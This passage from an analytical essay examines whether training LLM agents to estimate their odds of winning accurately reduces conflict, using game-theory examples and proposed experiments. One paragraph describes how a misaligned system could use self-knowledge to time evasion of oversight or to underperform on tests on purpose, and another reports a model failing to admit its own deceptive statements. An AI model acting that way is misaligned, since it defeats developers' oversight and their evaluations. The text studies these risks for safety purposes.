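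An agent can exaggerate to a client without privately expecting to win. But after Ying and colleagues steered agents towards deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified only 67% of its own deceptive statements, compared with 100% under neutral conditions. It may have come to believe its claims, or it may have been unwilling to admit that they were false.

An experimenter could combine these designs by replacing Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic with contests that agents can enter or decline. Following Johnson and Fowler's model, the experimenter could make the prize worth twice the penalty for fighting in one condition and equal to it in another. If agents' private estimates of winning rise only with the larger prize, that would be good evidence that winning selects for overconfidence. The experiment also needs a condition with random removal, because rewording the instructions might itself make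 agents more confident.

Researchers should also record how often agents fight at each estimated chance of winning. In the war simulation, any trait that made states attack more might have spread, including a willingness to fight at poor odds. Selection could therefore produce aggressive agents whose estimates are still accurate, and a calibration test would not detect their aggression.

### Fights that accurate estimates would not prevent

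*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives an example in which strength plays no part. Two copies of a model repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. A player does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 80 games per condition, divided equally among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model.

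More accurate knowledge of the game's length made war more common. War broke out in 65% of games when players did not know how long the game would last, nearly always in the first round, and in every game when they knew there would be ten rounds. In the last round a player has no future peace to protect, so it may as well attack. Its opponent can foresee this and attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Letting the players send public messages cut the share of games with war to 42.5%, so communication may help where better win estimates cannot.

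Shifting power can also lead accurate agents to fight. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A would win 70% of the time today but only 40% next year, because B is arming. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 to A. B can promise A 60 for good, but next year fighting will be worth 50 to B, so B will then concede no more than 50. If A cares mostly about the long run, it should attack now, even though both sides know all the odds, because nothing can make B keep its promise.

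Some agents may also be risk-seeking, perhaps because of how developers select them. Suppose a tournament keeps only agents that finish a dispute with at least 80 out of 100. No split gives both sides 80, but a fight between equals gives each a 50% chance of finishing with 90. Both agents should therefore fight, even though each correctly estimates its chance of winning at 50%.

### When accuracy helps an aggressor

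Accurate estimates can help an agent that wants to fight choose its victims. Suppose it has an 80% chance of beating each of five weak opponents and a 20% chance of beating each of five strong ones. If it thinks it has a 75% chance against everyone, it attacks all ten and wins five fights on average. With accurate estimates, it attacks only the weak ones and wins four fights on average. This halves the number of fights, but the weak opponents are no safer. If they also estimate their chances accurately, they may give in without a fight, which would look like an improvement if we only counted conflicts.

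Barkan and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems whose goals conflict with those of their developers or users. Such a system might try to evade oversight or acquire resources, and a failed attempt could expose it. Knowing when it would fail would help it wait for a better opportunity. It could also use this knowledge to deliberately score below its ability on a test. If it wanted 50 right answers out of 100 but overrated itself, it might attempt 50 questions and get only 40 right. Barkan and colleagues think the overconfidence of the models they tested would make the shortfall large enough to detect.

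Leaving agents overconfident would be a poor safeguard, because overconfidence leads ordinary agents into needless failures and could lead a hostile one to attempt more attacks. Developers should instead treat self-knowledge as a capability that can make a system more dangerous, and so test separately what the agent tries to achieve and whether oversight would stop it.

### Correcting only one side

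In a simple example, two equal opponents are dividing 100, and fighting reduces each one's payoff by 10. Each estimates its chance of winning either accurately, at 50%, or too high, at 65%. Each knows the least the other will accept, and they settle halfway between those two limits whenever a deal is possible.

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Result | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
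| 65% | 65% | Fight | 40 on average | 40 on average |
| 50% | 65% | Deal | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 65% | 50% | Deal | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Deal | 50 | 50 |

Correcting A alone prevents the fight and leaves A slightly better off. Most of the benefit goes to B, because B's overconfidence makes it hold out for more. Once A is accurate, B's developer has a reason to leave B overconfident, since correcting the error would reduce B's share from 57.5 to 50. Restraint also hurt GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulation, where it lost all its open-ended games against other models.

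B gains from overconfidence only if A knows that B will refuse an even split. If A assumes that B is accurate and offers 50, B rejects the offer and each gets 40. A could threaten to walk away from an unfair deal, but carrying out the threat would start the fight that accurate estimates were supposed to prevent. Correcting both agents' estimates avoids this problem, and this is easier when one company runs both agents than when competitors do.

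### Measuring agreements and losses

To find out whether better estimates reduce conflict, a developer should run the same disputes with neither agent trained, with one trained and with both trained, then compare the outcomes. The disputes with one trained agent would show whether either agent exploits the other. Most agents would face such disputes if developers trained them at different times.

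The main measures should be how often agents settle when a deal is possible and how much the two sides lose in total by fighting or delaying. The settlement rate alone can mislead, because total losses can rise even as fights become rarer. Suppose 30 of 100 disputes end in fights, and the two sides together lose 20 units in each, for a total of 600. If training reduces the number of fights to 20 but the loss in each rises to 40, the total rises to 800. Liang and Xu's models agreed almost every time but still lost a third of the possible gain, mostly through delay.

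Developers should also record the terms of each deal. Liang and Xu cite a finding that language models are more inclined than people to agree, which makes bargaining more efficient but may also make it less equal. Developers should include some disputes in which no deal suits both sides, because otherwise training that made agents accept anything would look like a success.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has a format that a study of conflict could adapt. Five leading models played both buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations. The software kept formal offers separate from conversation, so it could identify every acceptance and rejection without a judge. A study of conflict would need to add an option to fight and a cost for using it. If the fighting rate fell from 30% to 20%, with 400 disputes per condition, the margin of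 error on that 10-point drop would be about 6 points.

Before training agents to estimate their odds of winning, a developer could tell them the true odds in some disputes and not in others. If the agents fight as often and lose as much when they know the odds, training them to estimate those odds is unlikely to help. Knowing the odds could well make little difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 earned hardly any more in price negotiations when Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct probabilities about its opponent.
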